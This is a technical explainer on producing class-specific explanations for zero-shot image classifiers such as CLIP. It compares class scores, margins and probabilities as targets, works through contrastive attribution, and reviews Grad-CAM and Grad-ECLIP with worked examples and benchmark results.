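# Explaining zero-shot image classifiers for a chosen target class

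## What it means to explain a decision for one class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as "cat", "sofa" or "dog". Most classifiers learn a fixed set of classes from pictures that people have labelled. An image-text model is more flexible. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training brings the vector of a picture close to the vector of a phrase that describes it. Alec Radford and colleagues introduced the best-known model of this kind, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). SigLIP is a later model with the same basic design. Users can apply CLIP to a new classification task by supplying the names of the categories, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*.

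An explanation of a classifier's decision identifies what in the picture led to it. People usually want an explanation for a particular class. They may ask why the model predicted "cat", or why "dog" scored so low when the animal was a dog. The class they ask about, called the target class, can be the predicted class, the correct class or neither. Many published methods cannot provide this kind of explanation, because they describe the picture as a whole and would give the same description for any target.

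### How CLIP scores a class

CLIP's image encoder turns the picture $x$ into a vector. For each class $c$, the user puts the class name into a short sentence, or prompt, such as "a photo of a {class}", and the text encoder turns the prompt into a vector of the same length. Dividing each vector by its own magnitude leaves only its direction:

$$v = \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)}{\lVert f_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert}, \qquad u_c = \frac{f_{\text{text}}(\text{prompt}_c)}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(\text{prompt}_c)\rVert}$$

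The dot product $v \cdot u_c$ is then the cosine similarity of picture and prompt: 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The predicted class is the one with the highest similarity, as Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, write the rule. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a constant and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the constant as 100:

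$$s_c = 100\,(v \cdot u_c), \qquad P_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The number $s_c$ is the class score, or logit. Some authors divide by a "temperature" $\tau$ instead of multiplying; dividing by $\tau = 0.01$ is the same as multiplying by 100. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) still uses this rule, in the temperature form, as its zero-shot classifier.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat asleep on a sofa and the user lists three classes. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

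| Class | Cosine similarity | Class score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.27 | 27 | 0.952 |
| sofa | 0.24 | 24 | 0.047 |
| dog | 0.20 | 20 | 0.001 |

Only the gaps between scores affect the softmax, so we can subtract cat's score from all three. The exponentials are then $e^{0} = 1$ for cat, $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$ for sofa and $e^{-7} \approx 0.001$ for dog, and each is divided by their sum of about 1.051. The factor of 100 turns a gap of 0.03 between two cosines into a probability ratio of about twenty to one, whereas softmax on the unscaled cosines would give each class a probability of roughly a third.

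Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, describe this procedure as retrieval, since the model looks up the class nearest to the image. They also describe the text encoder as supplying the weights of an image classifier, which is more useful for explanation. The last layer of an ordinary classifier typically holds one learned weight vector per class and multiplies the image's features by each one. In CLIP, the text encoder produces that vector from a sentence. Both kinds of classifier compute a separate score for each class from the image's features, so a question about one class is a question about that class's score.

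### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers use "zero-shot" for both classifiers and explanations, with different meanings. A classifier is called zero-shot because it uses no labelled examples from the candidate classes, as Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) explain in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. It may still have seen pictures of those classes during training. CLIP, for example, learned from a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web, and many of the captions must have mentioned cats, but it never had a set of pictures sorted into the classes on the user's list.

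An explanation is zero-shot if it is produced without annotated explanations and without changing the classifier, though some auxiliary parts may still be trained. Earlier systems learned to write explanations from examples that people had written. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, object that such systems end up reflecting what their annotators wanted rather than how the classifier reached its answer.

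An explanation can be zero-shot even when the classifier is not. For example, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, may have learned the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection from labelled pictures. Much of the work on explanations in words deals with this case. A ResNet-50 has no text encoder, so CLIP is used only to connect its features to language. Moayeri and colleagues found that a linear map, the aligner, is enough to do this. They pass the same pictures through both models and fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that the classifier's transformed features, $W z(x) + b$, are as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for each picture $x$. The transformed features can then be compared with phrases encoded by CLIP's text encoder.

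The aligner works surprisingly well. Moayeri and colleagues used it to turn networks with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, into zero-shot classifiers. These were often competitive with a CLIP image encoder of about 80 million parameters, and in a few cases, especially colour recognition, they were more accurate. But CLIP takes no part in the ResNet's decision. The words in the explanation come from CLIP's space, and any error in the aligner carries over into the explanation.

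### Describing the picture and explaining the class

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example of the problem, in which a classifier labels a photograph "cat". Text-To-Concept, the method of Moayeri and colleagues, compares the features of the whole picture with a list of phrases and returns "cushions". TEXTER, the paper's own method, first creates a synthetic picture that activates the units that contributed most to the score for "cat", and returns "whisker spots".

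As a description of the photograph, "cushions" is fair enough, since cushions dominate the scene. As an answer to the question "why cat?", it has a basic defect, which the formula for whole-image matching makes plain. The value of a phrase $q$ for a picture $x$ is

$$r(x, q) = \cos\big(W z(x) + b,\; f_{\text{text}}(q)\big)$$

The right-hand side contains the image, the phrase and the fixed aligner, but not the target class. If the user changes the target class from "cat" to "sofa" or "submarine", every phrase keeps its value and the ranking stays the same. The same is true for a CLIP classifier, with CLIP's own image vector $v$ in place of the aligned features. The result is a class-agnostic description, meaning a description of the image that a method computes without reference to any class.

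Whole-image matching can appear to depend on the target class when the candidate phrases were chosen for that class. Researchers often compile the list this way, for example by asking a language model for typical features of a cat. Matching then returns cat-like phrases for "cat" and sofa-like phrases for "sofa", but only because the class determined which phrases were available. With one common list, the results for both classes would be the same.

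Whole-image matching measures how strongly a described feature is present in an image. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked ImageNet classes by their similarity to "red food", American lobster came out near the top, and within that class the uncooked lobsters had the lowest similarity. This is a good way to search a collection of pictures, but it doesn't show whether redness raised the score for "American lobster" in any of them.

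An explanation is target-conditioned when its calculation uses the target class, through the class score, the rate at which that score changes, or, in CLIP's case, the text vector of the class. Ozdemir and colleagues use the text vector. They multiply the image's value on each concept by the class's value on the same concept, so a concept counts heavily only if both values are large. Choosing a different class changes the class's values and therefore the explanation.

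The literature also uses "class-agnostic" in another sense. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) apply it to phrases that do not contain a class name. They collect 4,229 such phrases for ImageNet. One is "can be hung from a tree", which a language model produced for the class "swing" but which fits a monkey equally well. A target-conditioned method can easily use these phrases, because what matters is how it ranks them.

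Published explanations are mainly either retrieved phrases or heat maps. Retrieved phrases are the top-ranked entries in a concept bank, a fixed list of candidate phrases. A heat map colours the image according to how much each region contributed. Heat maps can also be class-agnostic. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) put attention rollout in this group, since it combines a network's internal attention maps without reference to any class, whereas their own maps depend on the text the user pairs with the image. Sammani and Deligiannis point out that for pictures of different dog breeds, a heat map may cover the entire dog without showing whether the snout or the ears made the difference. The phrase "a long snout" names the feature but doesn't show where it is in the image.

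### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separate two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A narrower definition of faithfulness is easier to use for an image classifier: the degree to which an explanation identifies what affected the model's score.

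An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and the consequences are legal.

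A reader could make the same error with the cat example by preferring "whisker spots" to "cushions" just because cats are known to have whiskers. Suppose the training pictures often showed cats on cushions, and the classifier had learned to score "cat" higher whenever a cushion was present. "Cushions" would then be the faithful answer, and a valuable one, since it would expose a fault in the classifier. Whole-image matching would return "cushions" whether or not the classifier had this fault, so its answer doesn't show whether the fault exists. "Whisker spots" is better supported because the calculation behind it started from the units that contributed to the class score, but the example alone doesn't establish that whiskers affected the score.

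Conditioning on the target class also does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because a method can respond to the class and still pick up material that had little to do with the decision. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) report that for a picture of a brambling, a kind of finch, both Text-To-Concept and their own earlier method, TEXTER, produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which fit many other birds.

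Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies. For example, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations* measures a phrase's faithfulness by how much the class score rises when the image's features move a small step towards that phrase. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about language models, warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The same caution applies to image classifiers, where a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

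### Which models the evidence covers

The published experiments concern CLIP-type models and ordinary image classifiers, most of them small by current standards.

| Work | Models |
|---|---|
| Ozdemir and colleagues | CLIP RN50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14; SigLIP ViT-SO400M/14 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CLIP with transformer and ResNet image encoders; BLIP, another image-text model; a transformer classifier |
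| Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024 | 13 CLIP models |
| Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025 | 38 vision models, both convolutional networks and transformers |
| Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025, and Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DINO ResNet-50, ViT and DINO ViT-S/8 |

In the CLIP names, "RN50" stands for a ResNet-50 image encoder and "ViT" for a vision transformer, a network that processes the picture as a sequence of patches. DINO is a way of training a network on images without labels. The coverage is less thorough than the table may suggest. For example, Ozdemir and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the RN50 version, and their comparison across the four models measures classification accuracy. It shows that their method almost fully preserves the predictions of larger models, but not that the explanations for those models are correct.

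Generative image-text models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer, can also classify images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) studies this use. Explaining a decision for one class is harder with these models because they have no ready-made score for each class. A researcher could use the probability that the model writes the class name, but that probability depends on the wording of the question and, for longer names, on several steps of generation. The explanation also takes more computation. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), testing the effect of hiding part of the picture may require running both the image encoder and the stage that merges image and text, then generating the answer word by word.

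The nearest counterpart to a heat map for one class is the Token Activation Map, which *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes. It relates the model's final-layer state at each image position to the output weights for one chosen word, so a user can request the map for "car". The map is itself a proxy and could be wrong, so a mismatch between it and the object's real location is not definitive proof of unfaithful reasoning, although *SPD-Faith Bench* treats it as such. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt attribution in these models more generally, because it finds that a method that ranks pieces of the image and words of the prompt together can rank the visual evidence too low. It proposes VTRACE, which rescales the two kinds of evidence according to how much each changes the likelihood of the response. VTRACE outperformed seven other methods on six benchmarks, but those benchmarks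 test visual reasoning, so they don't show how well it would explain a choice among named classes.

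## Choosing the class and the score to explain

Before asking for an explanation, the user has to choose a class and decide which number for that class the explanation should account for.

The class to explain is usually the predicted one. After an error, the correct class is often more informative, because its explanation can show what raised and lowered its score. Explaining the runner-up is useful when two classes score almost the same. A CLIP user can also choose a class that was not on the original list. Explanations for classes with very low scores need care, because a ranking of phrases always has a top entry, even if the class is "submarine" and the picture shows a cat.

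The number to explain can be the cosine similarity, the class score (100 times the similarity), the probability, or the margin, which is the target's class score minus a rival's. The similarity and the class score give the same explanation on different scales. The probability and the margin give different explanations because they also depend on other classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) expresses the difference as two questions, "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?"

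### What each number responds to

The gradient of a number with respect to the image vector $v$ is the direction in which a small change to $v$ raises that number fastest. The class score is $s_c = 100\,(v \cdot u_c)$, where $u_c$ is the text vector of class $c$. If we ignore for the moment that $v$ must keep a length of 1, the gradients are

$$\nabla_v s_c = 100\,u_c$$

$$\nabla_v \log P_c = 100\Big(u_c - \sum_j P_j u_j\Big)$$

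$$\nabla_v (s_c - s_r) = 100\,(u_c - u_r)$$

The gradient of the class score contains only the target's text vector, so a feature that raises the "wolf" score counts as evidence for "wolf" even if it raises the "husky" score just as much. The margin's gradient subtracts the rival's vector, so evidence that both classes share cancels out. The log-probability's gradient subtracts the average of all the class vectors, weighted by the class probabilities. This average comes from differentiating the softmax denominator in $\log P_c = s_c - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$.

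The gradient of the probability is $P_c$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so the two gradients point in the same direction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) compares them using Grad-CAM, a method that builds a heat map from gradients at a late layer of the network. The differences were barely visible in the paper's example, as expected, because multiplying a whole map by one positive number doesn't change its pattern. The choice did matter for RSI Grad-CAM, which adds up gradients from a series of images, presumably because $P_c$ differs from one image to the next.

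Because the probabilities sum to 1, we can also write the log-probability's gradient as a sum of margin gradients:

$$u_c - \sum_j P_j u_j = \sum_{j \neq c} P_j\,(u_c - u_j)$$

Explaining the probability means explaining the target class's margin over all the other classes at once, with the most weight on the most likely ones. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM heat maps. With only two classes, the gradients of the probability and the margin point in the same direction.

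They can still differ greatly in size. The weights on the right-hand side add up to $1 - P_c$, so the gradient almost disappears when the model is nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas warn about this problem for Grad-CAM. CLIP's factor of 100 makes it common, since a lead of 0.10 in cosine similarity over a single rival gives odds of about 22,000 to one. For a very unlikely class, the gradient of $P_c$ disappears but that of $\log P_c$ does not. The margin's gradient has the same size at any level of confidence.

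CLIP divides the image vector by its length, which the formulas above leave out. The exact gradient with respect to the undivided vector is

$$\frac{100}{\lVert f_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert}\big(u_c - (v \cdot u_c)\,v\big)$$

for the class score. The extra term removes the part of $u_c$ that lies along $v$, since making the image vector longer has no effect on the score. Yamauchi and colleagues keep this term in their 2026 method for ranking phrases.

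### A husky scored as a wolf

Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a husky in the snow with two classes, "husky" and "wolf". Suppose also that each similarity is the exact sum of contributions from three phrases, just as the concept products of Ozdemir and colleagues sum to the class's similarity in their concept space. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Phrase | Husky | Wolf | Wolf minus husky |
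|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| pointed ears | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| snow | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.24 | +0.02 |

Multiplying the gap of 0.02 by 100 gives a margin of 2, so the model assigns the wrong class, "wolf", a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$.

Fur ranks first in an explanation of the wolf score because it contributes more than half of the 0.24. This is correct, but it doesn't explain the mistake, because fur contributes even more to the "husky" score. Snow is the only phrase that contributes more to "wolf" than to "husky", so it ranks first in an explanation of the margin between the two scores.

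We can check this by deleting rows. Without snow, the totals are 0.21 for "husky" and 0.19 for "wolf", and the prediction is correct. Without fur, the largest contribution to the "wolf" score, the totals are 0.08 and 0.11, and the probability of "wolf" rises to 0.95. In a real picture the rows would not be independent, since painting out the snow would also change how the encoder represents the rest of the image.

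### Evidence common to every class

Adding the same vector $d$ to every class's text vector changes every score by $100\,(v \cdot d)$, so the gaps between scores and all the probabilities stay the same. The gradients of the margin and the log-probability also stay the same because $d$ cancels, but the gradient of the class score becomes $100\,(u_c + d)$. Two classifiers can therefore produce the same probabilities for every picture and still have different explanations for their class scores.

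The effect can be large. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) took two linear classifiers that differed only by such a shift and explained the class "bighorn" for both, using a grid of images from different classes. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The target's own image received 65.7% of the positive relevance with one classifier and 11.9% with the other. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a deliberate version, in which a small change to a network badly distorts the Grad-CAM maps for its class scores but leaves its probabilities, and the maps for them, unchanged.

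CLIP may have a related problem. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reports spots of activation in unexpected parts of CLIP's similarity maps and traces them to features that are redundant across classes. Its method estimates these features and subtracts them, with extra emphasis on high-scoring classes. This resembles the subtraction in the log-probability's gradient.

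Gairola and colleagues also trained new linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen image encoder. LRP placed 19% of its positive relevance on the correct image in the grid when they used the usual softmax loss, and 51% when they used a loss that treats each class separately and so penalises a shift common to all of them. Changing the loss didn't consistently improve Grad-CAM on ordinary networks. The CLIP classifiers used learned weights in place of text vectors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the problem affects explanations of zero-shot CLIP.

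### Measurements of class-contrastive attribution

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input, and class-contrastive methods do this for the target class relative to other classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) explained the classes "zebra" and "African elephant" for a picture that contained both animals. Plain layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the same map for both classes, with both animals highlighted. Their contrastive map for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra. They caution that contrastive maps always differ between classes but aren't always meaningful for every class.

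Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared three ways to build the contrast. Mean contrast subtracts the average explanation of all other classes. With 200 classes this average is so weak that the map hardly changes. Max contrast subtracts the explanation of the highest-scoring other class, which is the margin described above. For the two leading classes it produces exact opposites, and it leaves out the third class altogether. Their own proposal, weighted contrast, subtracts a weighted average:

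$$\phi_c - \sum_{j \neq c} \alpha_j\,\phi_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{P_j}{1 - P_c}$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the ordinary explanation of class $j$'s score. For gradient methods, this equals the explanation of the probability up to a constant factor, so the user can compute it with one backward pass.

Wang and Wang slightly changed the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the directions that each explanation indicated, and tested the effect on nine networks. Raising the class score did not reliably raise probability or accuracy. Weighted contrast raised both more than the alternatives did.

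Their other main experiment used five collections of similar-looking classes, such as bird species and car models. They selected pictures where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1, then blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as favouring the runner-up. On the bird collection, the runner-up's probability relative to the leading class rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.78 with the weighted version. When they instead kept only the regions marked as counting against the runner-up, the weighted map gave 0.14. The ordinary map gave 0.42, so it hardly distinguished evidence for the runner-up from evidence against it.

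Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated these experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and obtained similar numbers, but they couldn't reproduce the look of the heat maps. They also found an error in one published equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual perturbation limit was three times the reported value.

Their main criticism is that both experiments judge an explanation by its effect on probability, so a method derived from probability should be expected to win. This is a fair criticism. The results confirm that maps for the class score and maps for the probability explain different quantities, but they don't show that the score maps misrepresent the score. The weighted version's advantage also shrinks when one class dominates. For pictures where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1, keeping only the favourable regions gave the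 leading class a probability of 0.981 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the weighted version.

Eriksson and colleagues extended the work to a vision transformer, for which most Grad-CAM maps made no sense. A different method, which uses gradients to combine the attention maps of successive layers, separated the noodles from the rice in a dish of pad thai, and the contrastive version added detail. Neither group tested CLIP.

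### How the candidate classes change the explanation

Unlike the class score, the probability depends on which other classes the user lists, as does the margin if the rival is "the highest other class". Suppose the user adds "arctic fox" to the husky example, with contributions of 0.11 from fur, 0.05 from pointed ears and 0.07 from snow. Its total is 0.23, and the probabilities become 0.67 for "wolf", 0.24 for "arctic fox" and 0.09 for "husky". In the weighted contrast for "wolf", the weights become 0.73 for "arctic fox" and 0.27 for "husky".

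| Phrase | Wolf score alone | Wolf against husky | Wolf against husky and arctic fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 0.13 | −0.01 | +0.012 |
| pointed ears | 0.06 | −0.01 | +0.005 |
| snow | 0.05 | +0.04 | −0.004 |

All three signs have changed, although the picture, the model and the predicted class are the same. Snow favoured "wolf" when the only alternative was a husky, but it favours an arctic fox even more. An explanation of a probability is therefore incomplete without the list of classes. Near-synonyms cause particular trouble, since adding "grey wolf" to the list would make much of the explanation for "wolf" about the difference between two names for one animal.

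The same dependence can be useful. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP's Grad-CAM maps to outline objects. Maps computed from the class score for "boat" spread onto the water. The paper instead computes the maps from the softmax probability and adds background classes to the list, which suppresses the background regions without retraining.

### Several objects in one picture

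Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. This suits pictures with one correct label, but it can mislead when several labels are correct. In the earlier photograph of a cat on a sofa, "sofa" received a probability of only 0.047, although the sofa was in plain view. In an explanation of the probability of "cat", features of the sofa count as evidence against "cat". This is correct for a choice between the two labels, but those features are no reason to doubt that a cat is present.

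A sigmoid output, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each class's score $z$ to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other classes, so "cat" and "sofa" can both be close to 1. Its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the class score, so the two explanations differ only in scale. However, Wang and Wang prove that when a classifier uses a single sigmoid output to choose between two classes, that output plays the same role as the difference between two softmax scores, so it is already contrastive.

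Applying a sigmoid directly to CLIP's scores doesn't work, because the cat, sofa and dog scores of 27, 24 and 20 would all come out at almost exactly 1. The user would need to subtract a threshold first, and CLIP's training doesn't supply one. SigLIP's training applies a sigmoid to each pair of picture and phrase and learns an offset, so SigLIP's outputs suit this purpose better.

### Prompt wording

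Rewording the prompt changes the text vector $u_c$, and with it the class score and its explanation. The explanations of the margin and the probability change too, unless the rewording shifts the text vectors of all classes equally, in which case the shift cancels.

Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022), in *No Token Left Behind*, investigated why early CLIP models were sensitive to phrasing. They computed how much each word of the prompt contributed to the prompt's similarity to the image (the word's relevance), and found that the similarity often depended on only some of the meaningful words. The effect was clearest in prompts learned automatically from one example image per class. With one such prompt, CLIP labelled a necklace "bolo tie", and the relevance had moved from the class name to the learned parts of the prompt. Adding a reward for relevance on the correct class name during prompt learning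 raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.7% to 67.1% for one CLIP model, slightly above the 66.7% achieved with hand-written prompts. These results are for CLIP models from 2021 and don't establish how sensitive newer image-text models are.

Lin and colleagues found that the best prompt wording depends on the task. Averaging over many prompts improves accuracy on ImageNet, where each picture has one label, but it was not the best choice for outlining objects in pictures that contain several. They suspect that averaging makes the top class more prominent and suppresses the others. Among 20 prompts, they chose "a clean origami {}", which spread the scores most evenly over the objects present. Maps for "person" tended to cover only the face, and changing the class name to "person with clothes" partly corrected this.

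Changing the prompt's wording can produce better outlines, but it also changes the score being explained. If the classifier used "a photo of a {class}", a map for "a clean origami {class}" explains a score the classifier didn't use. The explanation should use the original prompt, or the original average if the classifier used several prompts. Repeating the explanation with a few other wordings then shows how much it depends on the prompt.

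### Which number to use

| Question | Number to explain |
|---|---|
| What in this picture matches "wolf"? | Class score |
| Why "wolf" rather than "husky"? | Margin between the two |
| Why "wolf" out of all the classes on the list? | Log-probability |
| What supports each of several objects in the picture? | Class score or sigmoid output of each |

For a wrong prediction, the margin between the predicted and the correct class is usually the best score to start with. It makes both classes explicit, doesn't change when the user adds a third class, and still works when the predicted probability is close to 1. If the correct class is unknown, the highest-scoring other class is a reasonable substitute, and Yamauchi and colleagues use this form of the margin when they test explanations. The log-probability is better when several classes have similar scores. If its gradient is too small to use,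 weighted contrast restores the scale by dividing the gradient by $1 - P_c$.

The choice may also depend on the attribution method, but the published advice conflicts. Lerma and Lucas recommend class scores for Grad-CAM, because of vanishing gradients, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite, with methods of the Grad-CAM family performing better on probabilities and path methods on class scores. Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from the mathematics, while the benchmark measures performance, so the benchmark deserves more weight on which combination works best in practice. But it can't determine which question the user wants answered. Wang and Wang also point out that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the final softmax, so a tool may explain the class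 score even when the method was designed for probabilities. The user should therefore check which of the two the tool receives.

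## Locating the evidence for a class in the image

To draw a heat map for one class, a method has to trace CLIP's match score for the picture and prompt back to positions in the image. The most direct way, taking the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, works badly. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) computed such gradients for CLIP ViT-B/32 and found a blocky pattern with no visible relation to the text. When they fine-tuned the image encoder on adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to mislead it), the gradients came to resemble the named object. But fine-tuning produces a different model, whose gradients don't explain the original one. Most methods therefore trace the score back only to a late layer, where each position already summarizes its part of the picture.

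### Grad-CAM on CLIP

Grad-CAM treats the activations of a layer as a stack of channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern and has a value at every position. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, apply it to CLIP in four steps:

1. Encode the picture and the prompt, and compute their similarity.
2. Take the gradient of the similarity with respect to the activation $A_{im}$ of every channel $m$ at every position $i$.
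3. Average each channel's gradient over the $N$ positions, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Add up the channels at each position, multiplied by their weights, and set negative totals to zero.

In symbols, with the class score $s_c$ in place of the similarity:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{im}}, \qquad L_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_m \alpha_m A_{im}\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has two channels. Their activations are 0.9 and 0.1 at the cat's face, and 0.2 and 0.8 at a cushion. If the prompt "cat" gives the channels weights of 0.6 and −0.3, the face receives 0.54 − 0.03 = 0.51 and the cushion receives 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12, which is set to zero. If "sofa" gives weights of −0.1 and 0.5, the face receives −0.04, which is also set to zero, and the cushion receives 0.38. The activations are the same for both prompts, so the prompt affects the map only through the weights.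 Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the class.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used Grad-CAM to study prompts of several words. In a picture of a red square and a green circle, Grad-CAM highlighted the circle for the prompt "a green circle". For "a green square", which matches neither shape, it highlighted both. They conclude that CLIP detects colour and shape separately and fails to bind them to one object.

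Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with their method, Grad-ECLIP. On 60 photographs, the map for an adjective and a noun together was almost the sum of the maps for the two words, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 between the combined map and the sum. The similarity was still 0.948 when the adjective didn't fit the picture. A heat map for a class such as "red fox" may therefore mark red things as well as foxes.

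Grad-CAM has particular difficulty with vision transformers. These networks add a class token that gathers information from the image patches, and CLIP computes its image vector from this token alone. The last layer's patch outputs therefore don't affect the score, and their gradients are zero. Zhao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM one layer earlier to avoid this, but the maps still marked many unrelated points. This weakens the "green square" result, which comes from a few pictures and a transformer-based CLIP.

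### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP starts from the point where the patches do affect the score, the last attention layer. In this layer each patch $i$ offers a key $k_i$ and a value vector $h_i$, and the class token has a query $q$. The layer's output for the class token is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{C}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{C}}}$$

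where $C$ is the number of channels. The attention weights $a_i$ are what a raw attention map displays. They depend only on the query and the keys, which the image encoder computes from the picture. The prompt enters later, when CLIP multiplies the finished image vector by the text vector. A raw attention map is therefore the same for every prompt, and so is attention rollout, which is built from these maps.

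To bring in the prompt, Grad-ECLIP takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to each channel of $o$. This is the channel weight $w_m$. Treating the score as linear in $o$ then splits it into one term per position:

$$s_c \approx \sum_m w_m o_m = \sum_i a_i \sum_m w_m h_{im}, \qquad w_m = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial o_m}$$

The inner sum is large where a patch's values lie in channels that raise the score for this prompt. Zhao and colleagues could have used each position's term as its heat, but CLIP's attention weights are extremely sparse, and such a map looks much like the raw attention map. They replace $a_i$ with a looser spatial weight $\lambda_i$, the product $q \cdot k_i$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

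$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_m w_m h_{im}\Big)$$

Like the attention weights, $\lambda_i$ doesn't depend on the prompt. The target class affects the heatmap only through the channel weights, so a patch that the class token gives little weight receives little heat for any class. To explain a margin, a user can take its gradient instead.

The maps are readable and respond to the prompt. In one photograph of a person, the map for "holding" highlights the hands. In a skiing scene, the map for "standing" highlights the legs and some sticks standing in the snow. The map for a banana covers the yellow surface in a photograph but follows the curve in a pencil sketch.

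Two of the design choices make the maps clearer but less accurate. Because the spatial weights are looser, the heat values no longer add up to an approximation of the score. Zhao and colleagues also run the attention layer with a single head, although CLIP uses several that attend to the picture separately. With the original heads, the maps include some of the object's surroundings. Zhao and colleagues present the single-head maps as better focused on the target, but CLIP classifies with all its heads, so the surroundings may have been part of the decision.

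They use only the last layer for images. In a retrieval test, where CLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption, adding maps from earlier layers made the results worse, and using eight layers was far worse than using one.

### Deletion and insertion results on ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels (deletion) or adding them (insertion) in order of heat. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Each of 100 steps changed 0.5% of the pixels, and the table gives CLIP's accuracy averaged over the steps. A better map gives lower accuracy for deletion and higher accuracy for insertion.

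The baselines include raw attention, rollout and Grad-CAM. GAME combines attention maps with gradients. MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery compare the text vector directly with the features of each image patch. M2IB searches for a compressed version of the features that preserves the match between image and text.

| Method | Deletion, correct class | Deletion, predicted class | Insertion, correct class | Insertion, predicted class |
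|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | – | 0.249 | – |
| Rollout | 0.408 | – | 0.280 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.352 | 0.268 | 0.253 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.343 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.289 | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.384 | 0.367 |

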